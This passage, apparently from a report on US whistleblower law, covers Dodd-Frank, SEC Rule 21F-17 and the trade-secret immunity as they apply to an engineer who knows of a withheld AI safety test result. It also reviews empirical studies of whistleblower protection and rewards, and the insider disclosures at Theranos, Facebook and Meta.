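In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the Commission. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owned data centres, said that it had dismissed him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the 180-day deadline under section 806. The Court rejected the SEC's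 own rules, which had treated people like him as protected.

The ruling leaves employees with less protection if they first report fraud internally, as most companies ask them to. An employee of a listed company who tells a manager about a fraud can still sue under section 806, but with a shorter deadline and lower damages. An employee of a private company who does the same is generally protected by neither law. To be protected under Dodd-Frank, an employee has to write to the SEC before the employer retaliates, which in practice means before telling a manager. Two federal appeal courts have also held that employers can force Dodd-Frank claims into private arbitration, because Congress banned that only for claims under section 806.

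### Contracts that impede reports to the SEC

A reward does little to encourage someone who believes a contract forbids them to claim it. In 2011 the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which prohibits any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC first enforced the rule in April 2015, against KBR, an engineering and technology company in Houston. KBR had required witnesses in some internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could be fired for discussing the matter with outsiders without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no witness whom the statement had kept from reporting, but considered the wording itself a violation. KBR paid $130,000, without admitting or denying the findings, and added a sentence saying that employees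 could report to the government without permission.

Private companies have to comply with the rule too. In September 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, paid $225,000 over severance agreements that let departing employees report to the government but made them give up any reward for doing so. The SEC objected that this removed a reason to report. When OpenAI's exit agreements became a scandal in 2024, whistleblowers cited the same rule in a complaint to the SEC.

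The rule lets the SEC act against a contract without waiting for a dispute over it to reach a court. But only the SEC can enforce the rule, and the penalties in both cases were small for a large company. The rule also protects only communications with the SEC about securities violations. A company can comply by adding one sentence about the SEC to an agreement that still forbids staff to tell a biosecurity official, a journalist or the public about a dangerous product.

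### When a hidden danger becomes a securities violation

All of the SEC's whistleblower provisions depend on a breach of securities law, and a company doesn't commit one simply by keeping quiet about a danger. To commit fraud, it generally has to knowingly or recklessly make a statement that is false or misleading on a point that would matter to investors, in connection with the sale of shares or other securities. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading statements, but omitting a fact does if the omission makes something the company said misleading.

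A case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, shows how withheld evidence of risk can meet this test. In 2018, Google found a software flaw that had exposed private data belonging to users of its social network, Google+. Shareholders alleged that executives had been warned in an internal memo that disclosure would bring regulatory scrutiny, and that the company had decided to keep the flaw quiet. Alphabet then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the shareholders' case over those reports to proceed, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it. The case concerned what Alphabet had told shareholders rather than the exposure of users' data.

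Listed companies publish such statements every quarter, so a worker who knows of a hidden danger can often find one that it contradicts. Private companies publish much less. *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, points out that AI employees can use Dodd-Frank when a listed or SEC-registered company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or soliciting investors. The ban on fraud also covers unregistered sales of shares, such as a start-up's funding rounds. In April 2025, the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private company that had raised more than $42 million for a shopping app, alleging that he told investors the app used AI to complete purchases when overseas workers were completing them by hand.

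In a private company, however, the misleading statement may be in a presentation that only executives and investors have seen, and the staff who test the product may not know what it says. If the company tells its investors about the danger in confidence, it has not deceived them, even though the public still knows nothing. Investors might even approve of an early release. A law designed to protect investors therefore protects the public only incidentally. The SEC's largest recent award is typical of the cases it rewards. In April 2026, a whistleblower received more than $50 million in a case about a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

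### The trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave companies a new right to sue in federal court over stolen secrets. Congress feared that they would use it against whistleblowers and added an immunity, now section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code. The immunity applies to claims and prosecutions under any federal or state trade-secret law, and it has three conditions:

- **Recipient.** The person may disclose the secret to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer. Journalists, researchers and the public do not qualify.
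- **Manner.** The disclosure must be in confidence.
- **Purpose.** The person must make it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

A person may also include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal, which the public cannot read. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation over a report of suspected lawbreaking may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any filing that contains it is under seal.

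The immunity is unusually wide because it covers any individual. The Act requires employers to mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that omits this notice can still sue, but it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from a worker who never received it.

The immunity has gaps even for someone who reports a crime. The Act does not excuse breaking into files that the person had no right to open. It gives immunity only under trade-secret law, so a company may still try to sue for breach of an NDA. The immunity may also fail to end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or what he meant to do with them.

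The purpose condition matters most for withheld risk evidence. The immunity doesn't cover a worker who suspects no breach of law but gives an official a secret test record because the product is dangerous. The company can still sue that worker, even if the official is the right person to tell and keeps the record secret.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), Bullock and Arnold argue that whistleblower law should cover serious dangers that break no law, because legislation lags behind technology. They cite Napster, a file-sharing service launched in 1999. By the time the courts found its practices unlawful, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005. Katyal makes a related argument about algorithms that discriminate. Because legislators have been reluctant to regulate AI, she looks to whistleblowers inside the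 industry to hold it accountable.

The objection to an exception for reports of danger is that companies need trade secrets, and that a vague exception would let a resentful employee take valuable ones and call it a warning. Danger is harder for a court to judge than lawbreaking, because almost any powerful technology is dangerous to some degree. A company also can't make information secret again once an official has leaked it.

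The objection is strong against a right to publish but much weaker against a right to inform the government in confidence, since federal officials who leak trade secrets commit a crime. Bullock and Arnold accept the concern and would limit protection to reports of "substantial and specific" dangers that go to appropriate officials or to someone inside the company. Extending section 1833(b) in the same way would keep its first two conditions and change only the third. Some workers would still report dangers that turn out to be minor, leaving officials with secrets they had no use for. That seems a small drawback if the agency can store the secrets securely. But the immunity currently covers disclosures to any local official in the country, and many of them could not do so, so a wider immunity should probably name the agencies that may receive such reports.

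### The withheld test result under the fraud laws

The company in the invented case is privately held, so section 806 does not apply to it directly. Its employee might cite *Lawson* to argue that the company is a contractor to the listed firms that use its model. After *Gibney*, that argument would probably fail unless the fraud harmed a listed firm's shareholders.

In variant A, the employee has nothing to report under Dodd-Frank, because the company has only kept silent. The employee would need to find a statement to investors that was misleading given the result, such as an assurance that testing had found no serious problems.

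Variant B is more promising. If the company sold shares while its published statement was false, the employee could reasonably believe that it had misled the buyers, because a model that helps people make biological weapons might expose the company to ruinous lawsuits. The employee could report this to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer, with protection from retaliation and the chance of a reward. The strength of the claim would depend heavily on what the investors already knew. Bullock and Arnold consider a similar case, in which a company misrepresents tests showing that its model can plan devastating cyberattacks. They say it is highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, and they doubt that an employee dismissed for telling the government would have any recourse.

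The employee would also have no claim under Dodd-Frank if they took the natural first step of telling a manager about the result and lost their job before writing to the SEC. Even a successful report might leave the danger in place, because the SEC can fine the company and compensate investors but cannot take an unsafe model off the market.

A contracted evaluator could report to the SEC too, and Rule 21F-17 would prevent the company from using an NDA to stop them. But Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation applies to employers, so an evaluator who has never been anyone's employee would probably have no claim if the company cancelled the contract. The SEC also limits awards for people whose firms do compliance work for the company they report, and it might count safety testing as compliance work.

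In variant B, the employee and the evaluator suspect a violation of law, so under the trade-secret immunity both could confidentially give officials the full test record. In variant A the immunity would not cover that disclosure, though they might still show the record to a lawyer to find out whether the company had broken any law, which is arguably an investigation of a suspected violation. If the lawyer concluded that it hadn't, they could describe the danger to an official in general terms, but the official could not check the claim without the record.

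## What studies have found about protection and rewards

Economists have tested whistleblower laws by comparing places, periods or industries where workers had more protection or larger rewards with others where they had less. Most of this research concerns fraud, because researchers can count the resulting lawsuits and settlements. The fraud research suggests that rewards bring in more useful reports. Research on workplace injuries suggests that protection from dismissal can prevent harm if employers who retaliate face heavy damages. There is much less evidence about dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

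### Who reveals fraud, and what it costs them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to establish who first exposed each large corporate fraud in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits against companies with more than $750 million in assets, leaving out suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. After some further exclusions, they had 216 alleged frauds. They searched the news coverage of each, about 800 articles per case, and credited whoever started the chain of events that led to its exposure. By this test, the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, was the first to expose Enron.

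Of the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves, employees exposed 17 percent, more than any other group. The news media and industry regulators each exposed 13 percent, auditors about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

Coming forward harmed the careers of many of the employees. More than a third of the 27 employee whistleblowers hid their identities. Among those whose names became public, 82 percent said that the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. However, this group is very small, and all of them worked for large companies in major scandals.

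Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger sample, drawn from lawsuits under the False Claims Act. This federal law lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. Of 897 employees who had complained internally before suing, 37 percent said their company had fired them. Only about 20 percent reported no retaliation.

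Surveys of ordinary workers give much lower figures. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, summarised by the CFA Institute, 22 percent of US workers who had reported wrongdoing said they suffered retaliation. The gap probably comes mostly from who is in each sample. Someone whose manager listens and fixes the problem has no reason to sue, so lawsuits overrepresent people whose companies treated them badly. The survey, by contrast, includes many reports about minor matters. An engineer who reveals a company's most damaging test result is probably more like the people in the lawsuits.

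Dey and colleagues also used professional networking profiles to trace the later careers of 89 whistleblowers who had worked at listed companies. On average, they started a new job about 1.1 years after leaving the accused company, and in 52 percent of cases the new job was at least as good as the old one. The researchers matched 86 of them with colleagues of similar age and position at the same company. The whistleblowers' incomes fell by 7.3 to 8.6 percent relative to their colleagues', and the difference lasted for up to ten years. The whistleblowers were no more likely than their colleagues to divorce or go bankrupt.

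These results are less bleak than those of Dyck and colleagues, but the income figure is rough. The researchers had no salary data, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. They also had no medical records, so they could not measure depression or anxiety.

### Protection from losing a job

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had encouraged employees to come forward. The share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18 percent before the Act to 13 percent after it. Their data end in 2004, only two years after Congress passed the Act, so this is weak evidence about its long-term effect. The researchers plausibly suggest that job protection might achieve little because a company can keep a whistleblower on the payroll but never promote them, and because a right to keep a job doesn't help if the fraud bankrupts the employer.

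Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used a better test of whether fear of dismissal keeps people quiet. They studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial cost of losing a job while leaving everything else alone. When benefits rose, workers filed more complaints about workplace safety with the regulator, which then found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. An earlier version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law which completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 percent. No existing law comes close to that, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

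Employees also stay silent for reasons other than fear of dismissal. Heese and Leonelli (2025) point out in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often don't know that a regulator has a whistleblower programme, or doubt that it will investigate their tip.

The best evidence that protection can prevent physical harm comes from the public-policy exception, the rule under which George Geary lost his case against US Steel. Fifteen states had adopted the exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared changes in injury rates between states that had just adopted it and states that hadn't. The study counted inspections that OSHA must carry out after a worker dies or an accident puts at least three in hospital.

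Adopting the exception reduced injuries by 11 to 13 percent. The reduction was clear within a year and lasted at least five years. The researchers got almost the same result from a separate set of records on workplace deaths, and found no change in deaths unrelated to work, which suggests that the states weren't simply becoming safer in general. They also estimated that the exception made violations found in routine inspections outside the construction industry 13.5 percent less serious overall. So employers seem to have responded by removing hazards.

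State statutes had less effect than the public-policy exception. Laws protecting whistleblowers may have reduced injuries, but the estimate changed with the method, and laws protecting workers who claimed compensation for an injury had no measurable effect. Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the penalties. Under the exception, a worker can seek punitive damages, which can far exceed the worker's loss, while most of the statutes allow only compensation. The few statutes that allowed punitive damages reduced injuries more than the rest. An employer who breaks section 11(c) of the federal workplace safety law faces no fine.

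The study can't separate the effect of protecting whistleblowers from the effect of protecting injured workers, because the exception protects both. Employers may have improved safety mainly because they expected more compensation claims, which raise their insurance premiums. The employees were also the ones in danger, so they had a stronger personal reason to complain than someone who learns of a danger to strangers.

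### Cash rewards

Dyck and colleagues used the health care industry to test whether rewards work. The US government pays for much of American health care, so fraud in the industry is often against the government, and the False Claims Act lets an employee who reveals such fraud collect 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent of those in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were. The difference is striking but rests on 27 employee whistleblowers in total, and health care may differ from other industries in ways the researchers didn't measure. For example, people who become nurses may be more willing to report a fraud that harms patients, regardless of the reward.

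Dey and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same kind of lawsuit in different parts of the country. A federal appeals court's decisions bind only the lower courts in its region. In 1994, 2002 and 2007, three appeals courts made decisions that increased what a whistleblower could expect from a False Claims Act lawsuit. One decision allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint. The researchers used 5,138 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012 to compare the affected regions with the rest.

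Whistleblowers in the affected regions filed 6.9 percent more lawsuits, with no matching fall elsewhere to suggest that they had simply moved their cases. The Department of Justice spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average lawsuit, which the researchers take as a sign that the information was worth pursuing. The share of lawsuits that the department joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent. All of these whistleblowers could already expect a reward, so the study measures the effect of increasing one. Introducing a reward where none existed might have a larger effect.

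Rewards may also discourage fraud before it happens. This is hard to test for the SEC's programme because Dodd-Frank applied to almost all listed companies at the same time. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used companies whose shares were held by certain state pension funds as a comparison group. Those states already had false claims laws that let employees earn a reward for exposing accounting fraud at a company in which the state had invested, so Dodd-Frank changed much less for these companies than for others.

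The sample covered more than 6,700 listed companies, according to the compliance news site Radical Compliance. After the SEC programme began in 2011, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent in the newly exposed companies relative to the others. Berger and Lee report that the state laws had earlier reduced it by 11.5 percent, and by more where the rewards were larger. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* adds that audit fees did not change significantly, so the fall in fraud doesn't seem to have come from much more expensive audits.

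Berger and Lee used a score instead of a count of actual frauds, since nobody knows how many go undetected. The score uses a company's published accounts to estimate how likely it is to have manipulated them, so a company that became better at disguising its fraud could look more honest. Berger and Lee also did not assess the programme's costs.

In a laboratory experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), financial rewards made participants considerably more likely to report a fraud that benefited their group at the public's expense. The rewards did not substantially weaken other motives for reporting, although a common worry is that payment undermines people's sense of duty. Public judgment encouraged reports when the public could see the harm that the fraud caused, but discouraged them when the public was less aware of it.

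### Reports inside the company

Dey and colleagues found no evidence that rewards lead employees to go straight to the government, which companies also fear because it deprives managers of the chance to fix a problem. The share of employees who had complained internally before suing did not fall when the rewards increased.

Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained records from a large provider of internal reporting systems and found that companies whose employees used these systems more tended to face fewer government fines and lawsuits. This suggests that a large number of internal reports is not a bad sign. It doesn't show that the reports prevented the fines and lawsuits, since a well-run company may both encourage employees to speak up and break fewer laws.

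The employees in the False Claims Act lawsuits had a worse experience. They said the company had ignored their complaint in 60 percent of cases, tried to cover up the problem in 10 percent, and opened an investigation in only 6 percent. Companies that dealt with a complaint properly would rarely appear in this sample. Very few of the employees had used a hotline, and some hotlines don't work. Dey and colleagues cite Eugene Soltes's test of 250 companies, which found that a fifth had obstacles to reporting, such as a wrong telephone number or a broken website.

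### Whether protection encourages false reports

Employers have long objected that whistleblower laws reward dishonesty. An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work could invent or exaggerate a danger, then call the dismissal retaliation. The company would have to pay for an investigation, and officials would have less time for genuine cases.

The field studies give little support to this objection. Dyck and colleagues found that frivolous shareholder lawsuits, which they had excluded from their sample, were less common in health care than in other industries, despite the rewards. The additional lawsuits that Dey and colleagues observed don't look frivolous either, because the government investigated for longer and more lawsuits settled. When higher unemployment benefits led to more safety complaints, inspectors also found more violations.

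But these results answer the objection better for rewards than for job protection. A false report doesn't earn a reward, because the government pays only after a successful case. Unemployment benefits don't depend on making a report. But with protection from dismissal, an employee might keep a job by making a report that turns out to be wrong.

In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) compared protection based on the whistleblower's stated belief with protection that required supporting facts. Belief-based protection was easier to obtain and produced more reports, both true and false. The participants who played prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect on employers. Requiring supporting facts reduced these problems.

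This is a serious argument against protecting anyone who merely claims to be worried, but a weaker one against the reasonable-belief standard in most modern laws, which requires good grounds. Laboratory participants also risk only a small sum by lying, while real employees risk their careers. Under the two-step burden of proof, an employer can still dismiss a poor worker by showing that it would have done so anyway.

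Fear filters out some weak complaints. Dahl and a co-author studied sexual harassment complaints in North Carolina after the state halved its unemployment benefits. The share of complaints that the responsible federal agency found to have merit rose by more than 30 percent. The people who stopped complaining presumably had weaker cases on average, but some of them had probably been harassed. A law that relied on fear to keep out false warnings about dangerous products would also keep out some true ones.

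When a company has withheld evidence of risk, it makes more sense to ask the whistleblower to identify a document than to prove that the model is dangerous, which would be a much harsher requirement. The employee in the invented case can name the test, its date and the people who received the result. An official who requests the record will soon learn whether it exists.

Protection may also harm cooperation, a problem separate from lying. In a laboratory experiment published in 2025, a manager could embezzle money, and an employee who saw it could trigger an investigation. The two then played a game that depended on trust. The results suggested that protecting the employee could deter embezzlement, but could also damage cooperation between the two if it made reports more likely.

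### What happens to retaliation complaints

OSHA completed 3,649 retaliation cases in fiscal 2023, up from 2,832 the year before. Almost three quarters of them, 2,688, arose under section 11(c), which protects workers who complain about hazards at their own workplace. Only 114 came under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 66 under the airline law and 16 under the nuclear law.

Few complaints have led to a remedy. In fiscal 2012, according to ISHN's *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013), OSHA dismissed 1,665 complaints, workers withdrew 565 and 405 were settled. Some of the dismissed complaints may have been true but filed after the thirty-day deadline or about a danger that the Act doesn't cover. In *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints*, the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, analysed 1,744 retaliation complaints connected with COVID-19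 and concluded that OSHA had given the workers little support.

In 2026 the Department of Labor proposed moving part of its whistleblower staff out of OSHA. According to JD Supra, OSHA would keep 76 employees, about 67 percent of the current number, to handle complaints under the workplace safety law.

In 2021, the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers, reviewed cases under whistleblower laws around the world. They found that whistleblowers lost most of the cases that courts decided on the merits.

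### What an engineer would lose

Suppose the employee who knows of the withheld test result is an engineer with a salary of $300,000 and $1 million in equity that has not yet vested. Suppose also that an engineer who reports the result has a 40 percent chance of dismissal, close to the 37 percent that Dey and colleagues found. A dismissed engineer would lose the equity, spend a year without pay and then earn 8.6 percent less, or $25,800 a year, for nine years. The total loss is:

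$300,000 + $1,000,000 + (9 × $25,800) ≈ $1.53 million

Because dismissal is not certain, the expected loss at the moment of deciding whether to report is 40 percent of this, or about $613,000.

The next table compares three payments that a law might offer, assuming that a dismissed engineer has an even chance of winning in court. The percentage award is based on the figures that Dey and colleagues used to estimate the average reward under the False Claims Act: an 18.5 percent chance of a settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20 percent share for the whistleblower.

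| Payment | What has to happen | Amount if paid | Expected value before reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pay | Dismissal (40%) and a win in court (50%) | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Double back pay | Dismissal (40%) and a win in court (50%) | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Percentage award | The government recovers money (18.5%) | $760,000 | about $140,000 |

None of these payments covers the engineer's expected loss. Even an engineer who could claim both double back pay and an award, as Dodd-Frank allows, would expect to recover less than half of it. Dey and colleagues found better prospects for the average whistleblower, who lost about $6,500 a year and could expect a reward of about $140,000. The engineer is worse off mainly because of the lost equity.

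How a court treats the equity therefore matters more than whether it doubles the salary. If the court counted the lost equity as pay, ordinary back pay would rise to $1.3 million and cover most of a dismissed engineer's loss. But if the company were private, the court would first have to value the shares. Reinstatement might also restore the equity, but Trevor Murray's case against UBS shows how long a whistleblower can wait for a final judgment.

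The award's value depends almost entirely on the size of the penalty. With the same chance of success and the same share, the government would have to recover about $16.6 million for the expected award alone to match the expected loss. Dey and colleagues' estimate of the average award may also be too low. Among the employee lawsuits for which they obtained court documents, the average settlement was about $15 million, which would raise the expected award to $555,000. But most whistleblowers would still receive nothing, and those who succeeded waited an average of four years.

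A contracted evaluator would have no salary or equity at the company to lose, but usually could not claim back pay.

### Dangers that bring no fine

Most of the benefits in these studies depend on a penalty. In variant A, where the company has broken no law, the award in the table falls to zero. Deterrence works similarly. Berger and Lee argue that managers tightened controls because they feared an SEC investigation and the cost of a settlement. A company that has broken no law has no such settlement to fear, though it may still fear bad publicity or new regulation.

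The research on workplace injuries is more relevant because it concerns danger. But the employers studied also faced costs when workers spoke up, including fines for breaking safety rules and higher insurance premiums. If an AI company faces no comparable cost, a law could protect an engineer's job without giving the company much reason to change its product. In that case, the engineer's disclosure would be useful only if the official who received it had the power to act or could warn someone who did.

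Warnings about future harm are also harder to evaluate afterwards. Researchers can use settlements and violations to judge whether a report of fraud or a safety complaint had merit. If someone warns that a model could help people build a biological weapon and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, the company may have fixed the model because of it, or nobody may have tried yet. The laboratory finding about public judgment also suggests that people may be less willing to report a harm that the public can't see.

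The findings of the unemployment-benefit study are the most likely to apply to people who report lawful dangers. Workers in that study reported more when losing a job cost them less, and their benefits did not depend on the government collecting money from the employer. A law could similarly replace a dismissed worker's income while the case continues. For the engineer, however, ordinary unemployment benefits would be far too small to make up for the lost equity.

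## Withheld findings at Theranos, Facebook and Meta, 2014 to 2026

Since 2014, insiders at the blood-testing company Theranos and at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, have revealed evidence that the companies' products harmed users. Few laws covered a danger to users, so most insiders reported it as something else, usually fraud on investors or a breach of rules that already bound the company. Reporting it this way often got the evidence to someone who could act on it, but did much less to protect the insiders.

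### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that it could run a wide range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. The company began selling tests to the public in Walgreens pharmacies in late 2013. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, recent graduates who worked with Theranos's own testing machine, the Edison, saw it give inconsistent results and fail quality checks. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the Edison detected 65 percent of infected samples in one trial of a syphilis test and 80 percent in a second. In its own report on the test, Theranos gave the figure as 95 percent.

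Few people could put these facts together, because Theranos made its staff sign NDAs, kept its departments apart, and did not tell the public that it ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines.

Shultz had better access than most junior employees because his grandfather, the former Secretary of State George Shultz, sat on the company's board. In March 2014 he wrote to New York State's laboratory regulator under a false name, and in April he took his concerns to Holmes. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent a scornful reply, and Shultz resigned. Cheung left at about the same time.

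Shultz and Cheung later spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2015 Theranos's lawyers confronted Shultz at his grandfather's house and accused him of revealing trade secrets. He refused to sign the statement they wanted, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal fees. A letter threatening Cheung with a lawsuit reached her at an address she had given to almost nobody, and she concluded that someone had been following her.

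In September 2015 Cheung reported the laboratory to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories. Its inspectors found practices that put patients in immediate danger. In 2016 the agency announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate, and Theranos voided two years of Edison results. The company closed in 2018.

Cheung could report a danger to patients directly because clinical laboratories, like reactors and airlines, have a regulator with detailed safety rules. But neither she nor Shultz had much protection against the company's lawyers, because Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not apply to a private company and the 2016 trade-secret immunity came too late for them.

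In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges that concerned patients. Fraud against patients was harder to prove because most of them had never dealt with her, whereas she had made her claims to investors in person. A second jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups.

### Sophie Zhang's refused severance

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, joined Facebook in 2018 to work on fake accounts and fake "likes". She found that governments and politicians were using them to exaggerate their popular support. In Honduras, she traced hundreds of fake pages to someone who ran the president's own Facebook page, and the company took almost a year to remove them.

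Facebook dismissed her in September 2020, citing poor performance, and offered her $64,000 in severance if she signed a non-disparagement agreement. She refused. On her last day she posted a long memo about her findings on the company's internal network, and BuzzFeed News soon obtained it. She told her story in full to *The Guardian* in 2021 and testified to a British parliamentary committee that October. Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities, and that it had taken down more than a hundred networks of this kind.

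Whistleblower law gave Zhang very little protection. No US rule required Facebook to remove a foreign president's fake supporters, so she had no obvious violation to report and no regulator responsible for handling her complaint. She kept her right to criticise the company by refusing the severance, but Facebook could still have sued her for revealing confidential information.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook's investors

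Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on political misinformation, found a way to report evidence about users under an existing law. Before she left Facebook in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from an internal network that ordinary staff could read. They included research on teenagers who used Instagram, which Facebook owned. According to one summary slide, Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls. That September, *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on the documents, and Haugen testified to the Senate in October.

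Facebook replied that the figure described only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems on the same slide, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. This is a fair objection to some of the headlines. The research also relied on teenagers' own accounts, so it could not establish that Instagram caused their problems. But it was evidence of a risk, and outsiders could not assess it while the company kept it private.

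Facebook had no general duty to publish the research. Haugen's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit legal group, therefore filed at least eight SEC complaints comparing the internal documents with what the company had told the public, Congress and its shareholders. In March 2021, for example, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that social apps could benefit mental health. John Tye, the group's founder, explained on *60 Minutes* that a listed company may not lie to its investors or withhold information that matters to them.

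Haugen gained the protections of the Dodd-Frank Act and a chance of a reward by going to the SEC. Those protections did not cover her sharing documents with journalists. Facebook never sued her for that, perhaps because a lawsuit would have drawn more attention to the research. She had also left voluntarily and had savings from cryptocurrency, so speaking out harmed her far less than it had harmed Jeffrey Wigand.

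But the SEC considers harm to teenagers only if that harm would matter to shareholders, and by 2025 the agency had announced no case against the company over her complaints.

### Research on children in virtual reality

Haugen's disclosures also seem to have made Meta more careful about what its researchers wrote down. In September 2025 two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children who used its virtual-reality headsets. They were among four current and former employees who had given documents to Congress with the help of Whistleblower Aid. They alleged that after 2021 Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block research on sensitive subjects, and advised staff to do some of it under legal privilege.

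In one of their examples, a teenage boy told researchers interviewing his family in Germany that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his superiors had ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their written record of what the boy had said.

Meta said that the allegations stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on virtual reality since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also pointed out that privacy law can require a company to delete data about children under 13 that it has collected without a parent's consent. That might explain why Meta deleted a recording, but not why staff could not keep an anonymous note of the danger.

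The most relevant law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects data from a child under 13. For a service aimed at a general audience, the duty applies once the company actually knows that the user is a child. A company can therefore be better off legally if its researchers never ask how old users are. The Act does not protect the job of an insider who reports a breach. Section 806 protects reports to Congress only if they are about fraud.

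### The states' case against Meta

A group of states sued Meta in 2023 over its effects on young users. According to an order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the states accused Meta of deceiving the public, treating consumers unfairly and breaking the children's privacy law. In 2026 the court refused to decide those claims in Meta's favour without a trial.

Just before the trial, Meta asked the judge to bar a Meta whistleblower from testifying, as a penalty against the states for failing to preserve evidence. The judge refused, calling the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*. Later in August she approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* adds that she had raised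 concerns about Meta's handling of legal privilege claims.

The states' settlement with Meta is far larger than anything the SEC has obtained on the same subject. Consumer-protection law suited the evidence better than securities law because the states only had to show that Meta had misled its users, not its shareholders. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the settlement leaves the default algorithmic feed unchanged and pays state governments, which have no binding obligation to spend the money on the children affected.

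Earlier in 2026 a California jury had held Meta and YouTube liable for designing platforms that harm young people. That case shows that a court can hold a company liable for a dangerous product without having to treat the danger as a deception. But usually only someone who has already been injured can bring such a lawsuit, so it offers little to an employee who wants to prevent the injury.

### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp's security

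Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, needed the law both to protect him and to make his warning public. In a lawsuit filed in September 2025, he alleged that about 1,500 engineers could access users' personal data without leaving a record. He also alleged that hackers took over some 100,000 accounts a day in 2022, and that by 2024 as many as 400,000 users a day were locked out (Schneier, *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security*). If Baig is right, Meta violated its obligation to protect users' data under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

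Baig first complained to his managers, then to Zuckerberg and the SEC. He also filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), Meta fired him in February 2025, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg about his report to the SEC. CyberScoop dates the firing to 11 April. Meta said that it had dismissed him for poor performance, that his claims distorted its security work, and that OSHA had rejected his complaint.

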